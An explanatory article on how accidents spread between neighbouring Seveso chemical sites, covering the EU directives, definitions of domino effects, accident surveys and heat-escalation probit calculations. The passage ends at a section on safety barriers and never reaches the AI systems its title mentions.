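# Domino effects between neighbouring Seveso establishments: how one site's accident becomes another's, and what that suggests for connected AI systems

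## Seveso establishments, major accidents and the meaning of a domino effect

In the chemical and petroleum industries, a domino effect is an accident that spreads from one piece of equipment to others and does more harm in total than the first event would have done alone. For example, heat from a burning storage tank can weaken the tank beside it, which then bursts and sets a third alight. Sometimes the next tank belongs to another company. For such cases, the Seveso Directive, the European Union's legislation on major chemical accidents, requires public authorities to identify groups of sites where one accident could start or worsen another.

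The Seveso directives are named after a town north of Milan. On 10 July 1976, a runaway reaction at a small chemical plant nearby released a cloud containing TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin, which drifted over the area. It affected about 37,000 residents, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*. The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, responded with *Council Directive 82/501/EEC on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982). Then a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,500 people in 1984, and a warehouse fire at Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986. Two amendments then widened the directive's scope, in particular to include the storage of dangerous substances (Joint Research Centre, *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*). *Council Directive 96/82/EC on the control of major-accident hazards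 involving dangerous substances* (1996) replaced the first directive and included an article on domino effects. The current law is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU on the control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2012), which the European Commission proposed mainly to match new EU rules on classifying chemicals.

At Seveso, one reactor failed and its contents drifted away, but no second plant failed, so the accident was not a domino effect. The law of 1982 accordingly contained little on the subject. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Domino effects in chemical factories and clusters*, credit it with mentioning domino effects, but the closest its articles come is a rule on installations less than 500 metres apart that belong to the same manufacturer. If their combined stocks exceeded the limits, the manufacturer had to give the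 authority information that took account of how their closeness might aggravate an accident. The rule did not cover neighbours with different owners until 1996.

### Sites, operators and authorities

In the 2012 directive, an establishment is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. An installation is a technical unit within it, such as a reactor with its pipework or a group of tanks. The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the site, and national law may extend the term to whoever holds the decisive power over its technical functioning. The boundary of an establishment therefore depends on who controls the site. If a company sells half of its chemical works to a competitor, one establishment becomes two, even though the physical danger is the same.

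Each listed substance has two threshold quantities. A site that reaches the smaller quantity is a lower-tier establishment, and one that reaches the larger is upper-tier and has stricter duties. An operator who holds several substances may have to add them under a summation rule, so a site can qualify without reaching the threshold for any single one. "Seveso establishment" is the everyday term for a site in either tier.

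Every member state appoints one or more competent authorities, the public bodies that enforce these rules. All operators must write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report, which sets out the accident scenarios they have identified and their measures against them. They must review it at least every five years. Lower-tier operators do not have to produce a safety report, so authorities have much less written information about how an accident at a lower-tier plant could affect a neighbouring site.

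In law, a major accident is an occurrence such as a large emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at an establishment, involves a dangerous substance, and leads to serious danger to people or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, and inside or outside the establishment. The definition doesn't specify how serious the danger must be, and IEEP's guide to the legislation, *Major accident hazards* (2022), describes it as not precise. The criteria for reporting an accident to the European Commission are firmer, and include damage of at least two million euros within the establishment.

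In 2022 the EU had 11,059 Seveso establishments, according to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). About 43% were upper tier and 57% lower tier, and Germany had a third of the total. The Commission puts the number of major accidents at 22 a year for 2019 to 2022, which looks too high on its own data. The accident database holds 87 published events for those four years, or about 22 a year, but only 62 of them, or about 16 a year, met the criteria for a major accident. Of the rest, 24 were near misses and one fell into neither class. Both rates may still rise, since a report can take two years to appear. They imply that between one establishment in 500 and one in 700 has a reportable event in a given year. Accidents that spread from one site to another are far rarer, and researchers who study them have to pool decades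 of cases from many countries.

### Fires and explosions

Most of these accidents begin with a loss of containment, in which a dangerous substance escapes from the vessel or pipe that holds it. What happens next depends on the substance, how fast it escapes, and when it ignites.

A flammable liquid that spills and ignites burns from its surface as a pool fire, which can last for hours. Gas or liquid that escapes under pressure through a hole and ignites at once makes a jet fire, a long flame like a blowtorch's. The flame points in one direction, and the worst case for a neighbour is that it hits the wall of another vessel directly.

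If the escaping gas does not ignite at once, it mixes with air and drifts, and a later spark can set the whole cloud alight. In open ground the flame may sweep through the cloud and go out, which engineers call a flash fire. Among pipes, steelwork or dense trees, the flame speeds up and causes a vapour cloud explosion, in which the expanding gas pushes the air ahead of it hard enough to create a blast wave.

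A BLEVE, or boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, can happen when a tank of pressurised liquid fails. Propane, for example, boils at about −42 °C, so on an ordinary day only pressure keeps it liquid. If the tank wall gives way, the pressure drops and leaves the liquid superheated, or far above its boiling point. Much of it turns to vapour almost instantly, and the expansion tears the vessel apart, sends out a blast wave and throws pieces of steel. A BLEVE needs no flame, and an overheated water boiler can fail in the same way. Flammable contents usually ignite, though, and rise as a fireball that lasts for seconds and gives off intense heat. Fire under a tank is a well-known cause of BLEVEs because it raises the pressure inside while weakening the steel. A BLEVE caused by one accident can therefore start another.

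### What counts as a domino effect

The 1984 disaster in Mexico City, which killed about 650 people, had all the parts of a domino effect. It happened at a site where the state oil company Pemex stored liquefied petroleum gas (LPG, mostly propane and butane). According to Swuste and colleagues, a leak led to a fireball and a BLEVE, which tore open LPG pipelines; flames from the pipelines caused further explosions, and gas cylinders flew through the air, some of them into the housing next door.

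The accident that starts such a chain is the primary event. The physical effect that carries it onward is the escalation vector, and an accident that the vector causes is a secondary event. To count as a domino effect, the chain must also have worse overall consequences than the primary event alone. Chen, Reniers and Yang (2022), in *Safety and Security of Domino Effects in the Process Industry*, match vectors to accident types. Pool fires, jet fires and fireballs spread by radiant heat or direct contact with flame. Vapour cloud explosions spread by overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure as the blast passes. BLEVEs spread by overpressure and flying fragments. Their table omits toxic clouds because a cloud does not break equipment. That is reasonable as engineering, but some researchers also count cases where a toxic cloud poisons staff at the next plant and they lose control of it.

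A domino effect is internal if the escalation vector starts and ends within one plant, and external if it crosses to another. The location of the victims doesn't affect the classification. Mexico City was an internal domino effect, although cylinders landed among houses, because all the equipment in the chain stood on the Pemex site. Swuste and colleagues point out that the Seveso directives refer to domino effects only between establishments. An establishment ends where its operator's control ends, so whether the domino article covers a fire that spreads from one tank to another can depend on who operates the tanks.

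Definitions differ beyond these basics. The simplest, given by the chemical engineer Frank Lees in 1996, describes a domino effect as an event in one unit that causes a follow-up event in another. It doesn't require either event to be severe, so a small pump fire that ignites the pump beside it would qualify.

Papers often cite the 1996 directive as the source of another definition, and Chen and colleagues list it as one. The words they cite come from the preamble, where the Council gave its reasons for the law, and describe establishments sited so close together that major accidents become more likely or their consequences worse. This description of a layout helps an authority identify dangerous neighbours before an accident, but it does not help anyone decide whether a past accident was a domino effect. The 2012 directive does not define "domino effect" either, but it defines "neighbouring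 establishment" in much the same words.

Genserik Reniers and Valerio Cozzani wrote the fullest definition of a domino effect, which Chen and colleagues adopt. The primary event may be accidental or deliberate. It may spread within the same equipment over time or to nearby equipment, in sequence or simultaneously, and the secondary events may trigger further ones. The overall consequences must be more severe than those of the primary event. Any second accident adds something to the total, so this last condition excludes cases only if an analyst reads "more severe" as "appreciably more severe", and analysts can differ on what counts as appreciable.

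Swuste and colleagues compare four definitions of a domino effect from the literature and find poor agreement among them. Researchers surveying the same accident records can therefore count different numbers of domino effects without anyone making a mistake. For neighbouring establishments, the most useful definition is Reniers and Cozzani's, restricted to chains that cross a site boundary.

### Measuring risk, and when two risks depend on each other

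Engineers estimate the danger from a site with quantitative risk assessment, or QRA. The analyst lists the accident scenarios, assigns each a yearly frequency, calculates how far its heat, blast or toxic effects would reach, and adds up the results. The British Health and Safety Executive first applied the method to chemical installations in the late 1970s, at Canvey Island on the Thames estuary. According to Swuste and colleagues, that study included domino effects within and between companies. A Dutch study of six installations near Rotterdam followed the British example but left out domino effects.

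A QRA yields two kinds of figure. Individual risk is the yearly probability that an accident kills a person at a given place, on the usual assumption that the person is there all the time. If scenario *i* has a yearly frequency f(i), and would kill someone at place *x* with probability p(i, x), then for rare accidents

individual risk at *x* = the sum over all scenarios of f(i) × p(i, x).

Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that each kill at least N people. The analyst calculates it by adding up the frequencies f(i) of all scenarios with N or more deaths, then plots it as a curve against N.

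Suppose a site has a single accident scenario, a fire that happens on average once in 100,000 years and kills everyone within 100 metres. The individual risk inside that circle is 1 in 100,000 a year, whether it holds one watchman or a canteen with fifty people. Societal risk also depends on how many people are there. The societal risk curve drops to zero after one death if the circle holds only the watchman, but stays at 1 in 100,000 a year up to fifty deaths if it holds the canteen. A domino effect that turns a small accident into a large one changes the curve in the same way, by moving frequency towards higher numbers of deaths.

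Adding scenarios together in this way is simple enough while each site is a separate source of risk. Two sources are independent if an accident at one leaves the probability of an accident at the other unchanged. The probability that both have an accident in the same year is then the product of the two probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The sources are dependent if this equation does not hold. Neighbouring sites can be dependent because an accident at A triggers one at B, or because an outside cause affects both.

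Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose sites A and B each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance that both sites have one in the same year is 1 in a million. If one in ten accidents at A triggers an accident at B, that route alone gives a joint probability of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the independent figure. If nothing at A can reach B, but both stand on the same river and a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000 would wreck them both, the joint probability is at least 1 in 5,000, even though neither accident causes the other. In all three cases, each site considered alone has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident.

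The remedies also differ. Greater distance, a blast wall or fireproofing on B's tanks can prevent an accident at A from triggering one at B, but none of these helps against the flood. The flood is a common-cause event, meaning that one cause makes several units fail without any of them triggering another. Floods, earthquakes and lightning are typical causes. A technological accident that a natural hazard sets off is called a Natech accident.

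The two forms of dependence can be hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues call a Natech accident a domino effect only if the damaged equipment goes on to cause major accidents at other installations. They considered and rejected a broader definition, under which every Natech accident would count, with the earthquake as the primary event and the ruptured tank as the secondary one. Under their narrower definition, an earthquake that cracks tanks on three sites is only a common cause. A domino effect occurs if one of those tanks then catches fire and the heat causes a major accident at a fourth site that the earthquake had not damaged.

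## What surveys of past domino accidents show

Engineers can test how a single tank behaves in a fire, but they cannot stage a chain of accidents across neighbouring plants, so they can only study past ones. Necci (2015), in *Cascading events triggering industrial accidents*, calls past accidents the only "experimental data" in the field and names missing information as the biggest difficulty in using them.

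Several research groups have searched accident databases for cases in which one accident caused another. The best-known databases are MHIDAS in Britain, ARIA in France, FACTS in the Netherlands and the EU's MARS, now called eMARS.

### The main surveys

Three surveys dominate the literature, and all of them cover accidents in the transport of dangerous substances as well as at fixed plants. Darbra and colleagues published one in 2010, and Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues published another in 2011. The largest is *The significance of domino effect in chemical accidents* (Hemmatian, Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues, 2014).

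| Survey | Domino accidents | Period | Began with a fire | Began with an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darbra and colleagues | 225 | 1961–2007 | 52% | 48% |
| Abdolhamidzadeh and colleagues | 224 | 1910–2008 | 43% | 57% |
| Hemmatian and colleagues | 330 | 1961–2013 | 47% | 53% |

The shares for fires and explosions come from a comparison by Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi and Casal, in *Fire as a primary event of accident domino sequences*. For explosions in the 2011 survey, Chen and colleagues give 53% instead of 57%. This looks like an error, because 53% and the 43% for fires don't add up to 100%, and Necci also gives 57%.

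Fires and explosions therefore start domino effects about equally often. The surveys differ by little more than chance would produce. If the true share were 50%, a random sample of 225 accidents could easily give anything from 43% to 57%. The surveys are also not independent. Darbra and Abdolhamidzadeh both co-authored the 2014 survey, and the three periods overlap by more than forty years, so many of the same accidents probably appear in all three.

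Fires and explosions start similar shares of domino accidents, but fires are more common overall, so an individual explosion seems more likely to spread than an individual fire. Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi and Casal cite an older collection of 5,325 accidents with 3.6 fires for every 3 explosions. Combined with the 2014 survey's shares of 47% for fires and 53% for explosions, this ratio makes an explosion about a third more likely than a fire to start a domino effect. This estimate is rough because it combines two different collections. In another collection, of 1,932 road and rail accidents, fires outnumbered explosions by nearly three to one, which would make an explosion about three times as likely to spread.

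The three researchers' explanation for the difference is that blast and flying fragments usually do damage further away than the heat of a fire. Two establishments often stand further apart than two tanks on one site, so explosions may well start more than half of the accidents that spread from one establishment to another, though none of the surveys tests this.

Necci reports that in the 2011 survey, pool fires made up 80% of the fires that started a chain, and vapour cloud explosions 84% of the explosions. Flammable substances were involved in 89% of the accidents Darbra surveyed. In the 2014 survey, LPG was the most frequent substance, ahead of liquid hydrocarbons such as petrol.

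Of the accidents Hemmatian and colleagues studied, 38.5% occurred in process plants, 33% in storage areas and 10.6% in transfer operations such as loading and unloading. The most frequent cause was mechanical failure (35.2%), followed by external events (29.4%), human error (24.6%) and impacts (16.7%). These percentages add up to more than 100% because one accident can have several causes. External events include natural hazards (6.1%) and sabotage (0.6%, or two of the 330 accidents).

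*Investigation and analysis of historical Domino effects statistic*, a fourth worldwide survey, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, covers 318 accidents between 1951 and 2012. Storage areas account for the largest share, 41.8%. Whether process plants or storage areas have the largest share in a survey seems to depend on which accidents the researchers found.

Much of the newer work comes from China. *Statistical analysis of major industrial accidents in China from 2000 to 2020* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers 478 accidents and found that the domino effects among them began mainly with explosions. *Statistical analysis of major chemical work safety accidents in recent 20 years* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers only 41 of the country's most serious chemical accidents since 2000 and found a domino effect in 22. The most recent collection, *Analysis and intelligent prediction of domino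 effect accidents in chemical storage tanks*, covers 255 domino accidents at storage tanks in China and elsewhere from 1970 to 2024. At least 143 involved atmospheric tanks, which hold liquids at about normal air pressure, and 95 involved pressurised ones. The yearly number of accidents in China rose until about 2010 and has fallen since.

### How far the chains go

Engineers measure the length of an accident chain in domino levels. The first level is whatever the primary event causes directly, the second is whatever the first level causes, and so on. Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi and Casal sorted the 330 accidents in the 2014 survey by level. The chain stopped at the first level in 282 of them and reached at least the second in the other 48, or about 15%.

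Fires and explosions tended to alternate. Of the 175 explosions that started a chain, 142 caused a fire, and of the 155 fires that started one, 103 caused an explosion. Most of the longer chains began with an explosion that caused a fire. A third accident followed in 30 of those 142 cases, but in only 5 of the 52 cases where one fire caused another and in none of the 24 where one explosion caused another.

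One likely reason is that a fire after an explosion burns among equipment the blast has already damaged, and the site may have lost its means of fighting the fire. This happened in 1984 at a refinery in Romeoville, Illinois, where 17 people died. Cetinyokus, Gecer and Cetinyokus (2025), in *Determination of safety distances for domino effects of process accidents*, record damage there to the electricity supply and the fire-extinguishing systems.

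Xiang and colleagues found 2.5 first-level sequences for every second-level one in China. If they counted each chain once, about 29% went beyond the first level, roughly twice the share in the worldwide survey. Accidents in China may spread further, but a simpler explanation is that Xiang and colleagues began with major accidents, and longer chains are more likely to end as major accidents.

### How many accidents crossed from one site to another

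None of the surveys reports how many of these accidents spread from one company's site to another's, which would be the most important number for Seveso groups. They classify accidents by country, substance, cause, type of activity and sequence, but not by who operated the equipment at each step. About a quarter of the 330 accidents in the 2014 survey happened during transport or transfer, and many of those, such as a chain of exploding rail tankers, had no second site to spread to.

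A fire that spreads from a neighbouring site is an external event for the site it reaches. Chen and colleagues break down only 6.7 of the 29.4 percentage points in the external events category, into natural hazards and sabotage. The other 22.7 could include accidents that began at a neighbouring site, along with many other kinds of event.

Swuste and colleagues class three of the accidents that most influenced the field as internal domino effects: Mexico City, the fire at the Feyzin refinery in France in 1966, and the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England in 1974. Texas City in 1947, which they regard as the first documented domino accident, is a better candidate for an external one. A ship loaded with ammonium nitrate caught fire in the port and detonated, and other ships and an oil store on land then exploded. Nearly 600 people died.

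Some records note damage outside the site, but this doesn't show that the accident spread to a neighbouring establishment. Cetinyokus and colleagues list recent domino accidents in the Czech Republic (2018), France (2021) and Romania (2023) that each caused more than half a million euros of off-site damage. That damage could have been a neighbour's ruptured tank or just broken windows.

Inspectors have described a few cross-site cases. In 2009, some thirty people from 19 countries, most of them Seveso inspectors, met in Norway to discuss industrial parks and domino effects. *Chemical Hazards Risk Management in Industrial Parks and Domino Effect Establishments* (Larsen, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) lists the six accidents and near misses that the participants described, including Toulouse and Buncefield. In another of the six, an oxygen tank at a Seveso company exploded and damaged the surrounding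 sites.

The fourth was a pool fire at Priolo in Sicily in 2006. It burned in a pipe rack where several operators' pipelines lay side by side, with no distance between them. Firefighting exhausted the capacity of the water line.

The fifth began with a power failure at a Belgian refinery in 2008. The refinery's flare, which burns off waste gas, stopped working properly and released hydrocarbon droplets that left an oily film over the area. A worker at a neighbouring site went to hospital with breathing problems. Two days later, at a third site, a man was changing an oxygen bottle when a small jet fire burned his arm, probably because the oxygen had reacted with the film. This fire was the second accident in the chain, and it was so small that few surveys would include it.

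In the sixth case, at Aarhus in Denmark in 2008, palm oil burned next to an upper-tier establishment that stored methanol and formalin, but the fire did not spread. Even though the meeting was about domino effects, Priolo was the only large accident of the six, except perhaps Buncefield, in which several operators' equipment clearly burned together. The participants did not attempt a complete count, but the list fits the view that external domino effects are rare.

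### Mexico City, Buncefield, Rouen and Toulouse

The Mexico City accident is the deadliest domino effect on record, but its casualty figures are uncertain. Swuste and colleagues put the number of dead at about 650, and Chen and colleagues at more than 500. Estimates of the number injured range from 6,400, in the list by Cetinyokus and colleagues, to 7,000. Since the figures vary this much for the most famous case, there is little reason to trust the details reported for obscure ones.

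The Mexico City accident was an internal domino effect, but it is still good evidence about the physics, because flames and fragments would have travelled just as far if two companies had shared the terminal. It does not show whether a second company would have known what was on the other side of the fence or received a warning in time, so it is poor evidence about neighbours.

In December 2005, a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed with petrol, and the vapour formed a cloud and exploded. Bom (2022) reports in *Collaboration on Safety in Dutch Chemical clusters* that the explosion injured over 40 people. The industrial park beside the depot had more than 600 businesses, and according to Larsen and colleagues the explosion destroyed 80 of them or left their premises unusable.

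The first accident wrecked the offices and warehouses, and they would count as part of a chain only if the damage had set off further accidents there, though people often picture a domino effect between companies this way. The fire inside the depot is a stronger case for a domino effect because it spread through more than 20 tanks. Three companies operated parts of the depot, so the fire may have crossed from one operator's establishment to another's.

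On 26 September 2019, a fire in Rouen, France, burned part of the storage area at Lubrizol and warehouses belonging to its neighbour, Normandie Logistique. Lubrizol is an upper-tier establishment that makes lubricant additives, and more than 5,250 tonnes of chemicals burned there. Nobody died, but the smoke plume stretched for over 20 kilometres, and farmers had to destroy crops. Inspectors had visited Lubrizol twenty days earlier but had concentrated on the production units, not on storage.

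Normandie Logistique was not a Seveso establishment and came under France's lighter rules for warehouses. Lubrizol said that camera footage and witnesses showed the first flames were outside its site, but Normandie Logistique rejected this. If the fire started at Lubrizol, it spread from an upper-tier Seveso establishment to an ordinary warehouse, and if it started at the warehouse, it spread the other way. In either case, a domino group made up only of Seveso establishments would have left out Normandie Logistique.

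A very large explosion among other industrial sites does not necessarily start a second major accident. In September 2001, a large amount of ammonium nitrate residue detonated at a fertiliser plant in an industrial park in Toulouse. Larsen and colleagues count 30 deaths. The explosion also sent thousands to hospital and devastated the surroundings, but it caused no notable domino effects. The number of people an explosion kills is a poor guide to whether it will spread. A survey of domino accidents would not include Toulouse, because it covers only accidents that spread.

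### Why the surveys do not give the probability of escalation

An analyst could estimate the probability that a fire or explosion spreads by dividing the number that spread by the number that could have spread. A survey of domino accidents includes only those that spread, so it cannot give this probability by itself.

Some researchers have started from wider collections of accidents and calculated the share that involved a domino effect. That share depends heavily on which accidents they include, and it is not the probability that the next fire will spread. Necci reports that Ronza and colleagues found 108 domino accidents among 828 in ports (13%), while Kourniotis and colleagues found a share of 39% among 207 major accidents. In the Chinese study by Li and colleagues, which was limited to the worst accidents, the share was 54%. Of the 167 accidents involving a BLEVE that Hemmatian, Planas-Cuchi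 and Casal collected, 127 (76%) were part of a domino sequence.

The main problem is that severe accidents are much more likely to enter a database. In a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 fires break out near other equipment and 20 of them spread, a true rate of 2%. If the databases include nine in ten of the fires that spread but only one in ten of the others, they will contain 18 fires that spread and 98 that did not. The rate calculated from those records would be about 16%, about eight times the true rate.

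The same problem affects comparisons of severity. Necci notes that domino accidents in the collection by Kourniotis and colleagues were more likely than accidents in general to kill many people, and concludes that domino accidents are usually more severe. That is probably true, but part of the difference comes from how researchers chose the cases. The usual definition of a domino accident already includes greater severity, and a chain that killed nobody is less likely to be on file.

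The surveys probably also undercount accidents in developing countries. Developed countries account for 71% of the accidents collected by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, and for 76% and 81% in the surveys of 2014 and 2010. For much of the period these countries had most of the chemical industry, but they also had most of the databases. Of the 84 domino accidents from this century in the 2014 survey, only about 35 happened in developing countries. Li and colleagues looked at just 41 accidents and found 22 in China alone. Their study runs ten years longer, but its selection was so narrow that the worldwide surveys have probably missed many Chinese cases.

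Accidents can also cluster in time because of how the records were compiled. The worldwide list by Cetinyokus and colleagues has 26 domino accidents between 1951 and 2023, of which eleven happened in 2009 and none in the next three years. Someone probably searched for cases from 2009 with unusual care, since chemical plants are unlikely to have been that much more dangerous for a single year. The 2009 entries include a fireworks fire in Agra, India, that spread to nearby shops, which a stricter compiler would have left out. Trends over decades also need careful interpretation, because a rise in recorded accidents can reflect more plants, worse safety or better record-keeping.

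Records of near misses would help most, but they are the hardest to find. The EU database contains some, but national authorities submit only those they consider instructive. The Aarhus fire is documented because an inspector happened to describe it at a workshop. If an operator puts out a pump fire beside a propane tank in ten minutes, there is usually no public record that the tank was in danger. Engineers who need a probability of escalation therefore calculate it from the heat, blast or impact that the equipment can withstand.

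## How heat from a fire breaks equipment on another site

Heat is the slowest of the escalation vectors. A blast wave wrecks a tank in a fraction of a second, but a steel tank near a fire usually holds for several minutes, which gives firefighters time to cool it. To find the probability that the fire spreads, an engineer has to estimate how long the tank would hold and how soon help would arrive.

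### From the flame to the tank wall

A fire on one site heats a tank on the next mainly by radiation, and an ordinary fence does little to stop it. Ricci, Misuri and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Industrial Sites to Interface Fires and Wildfires*, calculate the heat that reaches a tank from a forest fire as a product of three numbers:

heat received = emissive power × view factor × transmissivity.

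Emissive power is the heat that each square metre of flame gives off, in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²). The view factor, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the tank's field of view that the flame fills. Transmissivity is the share of the heat that gets through the air. Ricci and colleagues set it to 1, which slightly overstates the danger. A flame at 1,200 K (about 930 °C) gives off 118 kW/m². If the view factor is 0.13, about 15 kW/m² reaches the tank, which is about fifteen times the heat of strong sunlight.

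The heat reaching equipment falls with distance because the flame fills less of the view from the equipment. Far from a fire, doubling the distance cuts the heat to about a quarter. Close to a wide fire, the heat falls more slowly.

The tank wall then heats up and passes some of the heat to the contents. Liquid carries heat away from the steel much better than vapour does, so the wall usually gets hottest above the liquid level. Typical vessel steel loses strength rapidly above 700 K (about 430 °C), according to Necci. In a closed vessel, the warming contents also raise the pressure. A safety valve can release some of the pressure, but it does not cool the wall. The vessel breaks when the stress in the hot steel exceeds its strength.

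The time to failure is the interval between the start of the fire and the break. A fire can also spread without breaking a wall. Its heat can melt seals or ignite the vapour around the rim of a floating-roof tank, whose roof rests on the liquid.

### Escalation thresholds

The simplest way to decide whether a fire could spread is to compare the heat on the target with an escalation threshold. Below that intensity, engineers treat damage that spreads the accident as not credible. For lasting fires (pool fires and jet fires), Chen and colleagues list thresholds of 15 kW/m² for atmospheric tanks and 45 kW/m² for pressurised vessels, with safety distances of 50 metres and 25 metres respectively from the edge of the flame. Pressurised vessels tolerate more heat mainly because their walls are thicker. For example, the invented tank farm in *Quantitative risk assessment of domino effect in Natech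 scenarios triggered by lightning* (Misuri, Antonioni and Cozzani, 2020) has petrol tanks with walls 12.5 mm thick and LPG vessels with walls 24 mm thick.

Short fires need different criteria. A fireball lasts only seconds, so Chen and colleagues list its threshold as 100 kW/m² for atmospheric tanks and consider escalation to pressurised vessels unlikely. A flash fire threatens only the floating-roof tanks it touches.

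These values are a matter of judgement. Cozzani, Gubinelli and Salzano (2006), in *Escalation Thresholds in the Assessment of Domino Accidental Events*, revised the thresholds because the criteria in use were so uncertain, but sources still disagree. Others give 30 or 37.5 kW/m², and national screening values vary even more.

A threshold works well as a filter. Misuri and colleagues used 15 and 45 kW/m² to pick out the tanks that a given fire could endanger, and calculated probabilities only for those, which saves a great deal of work in a cluster with hundreds of tanks. But a threshold does not indicate how likely the damage is, or usually how long the fire has to last to cause it.

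The second omission can be serious. In *Improved pool fire-initiated domino effect assessment in atmospheric tank farms*, Amin, Scarponi and colleagues (2024) simulated a small tank of 12.7 m³, half full, under a steady 10 kW/m², two-thirds of the usual threshold of 15 kW/m². Its structure was unaffected for 11 minutes, but it failed after about 20. They recommend stating a time with every threshold, such as 10 kW/m² for 20 minutes, and avoiding thresholds in quantitative risk assessment where possible. This was a severe case because the tank had the thinnest wall in their study and no cooling. A threshold of 15 kW/m² makes more sense if firefighters can be relied on to arrive within 15 minutes.

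Safety distances can also be too short for a large fire. Ricci and colleagues modelled a large petrol tank 70 metres from a forest, further than the British Health and Safety Executive and several national regulations require. They assumed flames 35 metres long along a front of unlimited width, and calculated an 88% probability that the tank would fail.

### The probit method

A probit model replaces the yes or no of a threshold with a probability. Toxicologists use the method to relate a dose of poison to the share of people it kills, and engineers have adapted it to equipment. It has two steps:

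Y = a + b ln(D)

probability of damage = Φ(Y − 5).

D is the dose, which for blast is the overpressure, and a and b are constants that depend on the type of dose and target. Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A Y of 4 means a probability of 16%, 5 means 50% and 6 means 84%.

For fire, Landucci, Gubinelli and colleagues (2009), in *The assessment of the damage probability of storage tanks in domino events*, used the time to failure in place of the dose. They developed simple formulas for it from more detailed models of how vessel walls fail. For an atmospheric tank, with the coefficients as Ricci and colleagues give them, the formula is

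ln(t) = 9.877 − 1.128 ln(I) − 0.00002667 V,

where t is the time to failure in seconds, I the heat on the tank in kW/m² and V its volume in cubic metres. Doubling the heat cuts the time by slightly more than half.

Pressurised vessels have two formulas, which Landucci, Antonioni and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistic Assessment of Domino Effect Triggered by Fire*, set out in the same units. For a vessel that receives radiation from a distant fire,

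ln(t) = 8.845 V^0.032 − 0.95 ln(I),

and for one that flames surround completely,

ln(t) = 10.970 V^0.026 − 1.29 ln(I).

In these formulas, larger pressurised vessels take longer to fail, probably because a wider vessel needs thicker steel to hold the same pressure. Larger atmospheric tanks fail slightly sooner.

The probit then compares the time to failure with the time that emergency teams need. The 2009 method assumes that the teams have a 10% chance of having protected the tank within 5 minutes of the start of the fire, and a 90% chance within 20 minutes. A tank that would fail after 5 minutes therefore has a 90% probability of damage, and one that would hold for 20 minutes has a 10% probability. These two points fix the constants:

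Y = 9.257 − 1.849 ln(t), with t now in minutes.

Chen and colleagues reverse the two points, printing 10% for a tank that fails after 5 minutes and 90% for one that fails after 20. Their version implies that a tank is safer the sooner it fails, which contradicts the minus sign in the formula.

In this method, the tank always fails at time t if nobody intervenes. The probability covers only the uncertainty about whether the emergency teams will be quick enough, not any uncertainty about the steel.

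### A tank of 5,000 cubic metres

Suppose a neighbour's fire puts a steady 15 kW/m² on an atmospheric tank of 5,000 m³. The first formula gives

ln(t) = 9.877 − 1.128 × 2.708 − 0.133 = 6.689,

so t is about 803 seconds, or 13.4 minutes. The probit is then

Y = 9.257 − 1.849 × ln(13.4) = 4.46,

and Φ(−0.54) is 29%. The table repeats the calculation for stronger fires. Its last column uses a constant of 10.539 instead of 9.257, which Ricci and colleagues derived for emergency teams that take twice as long.

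| Heat on the tank | Time to failure | Probability of damage | Probability if the response takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kW/m² | 13.4 minutes | 29% | 77% |
| 20 kW/m² | 9.7 minutes | 52% | 91% |
| 30 kW/m² | 6.1 minutes | 82% | 99% |

Misuri and colleagues obtained a similar result for a somewhat larger tank of 6,511 m³, which lasted 774 seconds at 15.2 kW/m² and had a 32% probability of damage.

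In the first row, the probability of damage is already 29% at 15 kW/m², the threshold at which damage is supposed to become credible. For a 100 m³ pressurised vessel at its own threshold of 45 kW/m², it is 33%. An analyst who discards every target just below the threshold is therefore treating a chance of more than one in four as zero. Even at 10 kW/m², the 5,000 m³ tank has an 8% probability of damage if the fire lasts at least 21 minutes.

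Ricci and colleagues doubled the response time because smoke and several fires at once would hamper crews in a wildfire. The response could also be delayed when the fire is on someone else's site, because the tank's operator may learn of it late and the nearest crew may be busy at the source. The standard figures of 5 and 20 minutes could therefore be too short for external domino effects. At 15 kW/m², the delay raises the probability from 29% to 77%.

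The probability of damage also depends on the kind of fire. In the tank farm studied by Misuri and colleagues, a fire confined to the top of a petrol tank exposed the neighbouring tanks to 15 to 18 kW/m², with damage probabilities between 32% and 43%. If a tank burst and its petrol burned in the basin around it, three other petrol tanks received 23 to 43 kW/m², and the probabilities rose to between 65% and 96%. The same fire exposed two pressurised vessels, one of ammonia and one of LPG, to about 75 kW/m², with damage probabilities of 58% and 66%.

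A damaged vessel's contents can endanger a larger area than the fire that damaged it. In their 2012 paper, Landucci and colleagues considered a hydrogen pipeline about 20 metres from ten pressurised ammonia tanks. A jet fire from the pipeline exposed the first tank to 74 kW/m², giving it a time to failure of 983 seconds and about an 18% probability of damage. The flame endangered only four tanks, but the ammonia cloud from a broken tank extended the area where individual risk reaches 1 in 10 million a year to about 300 metres from the fire. That area included many other facilities.

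The same paper also shows how sensitive the method is. For the three tanks that the flame did not touch, the times it reports are two to three times what its own formula gives. The formula is probably sound, since the times that Misuri and colleagues report for pressurised vessels agree with it. For the tank at 50 kW/m², using the reported time instead of the formula's lowers the probability from about 35% to about 5%.

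### Safety barriers

Fireproofing, water sprays and fire crews all lower the probability of damage, and analysts describe each with two numbers. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the barrier is unavailable when a fire starts. Effectiveness is the chance that it prevents escalation once it is working. The probability that a barrier protects the tank is therefore

(1 − probability of failure on demand) × effectiveness.

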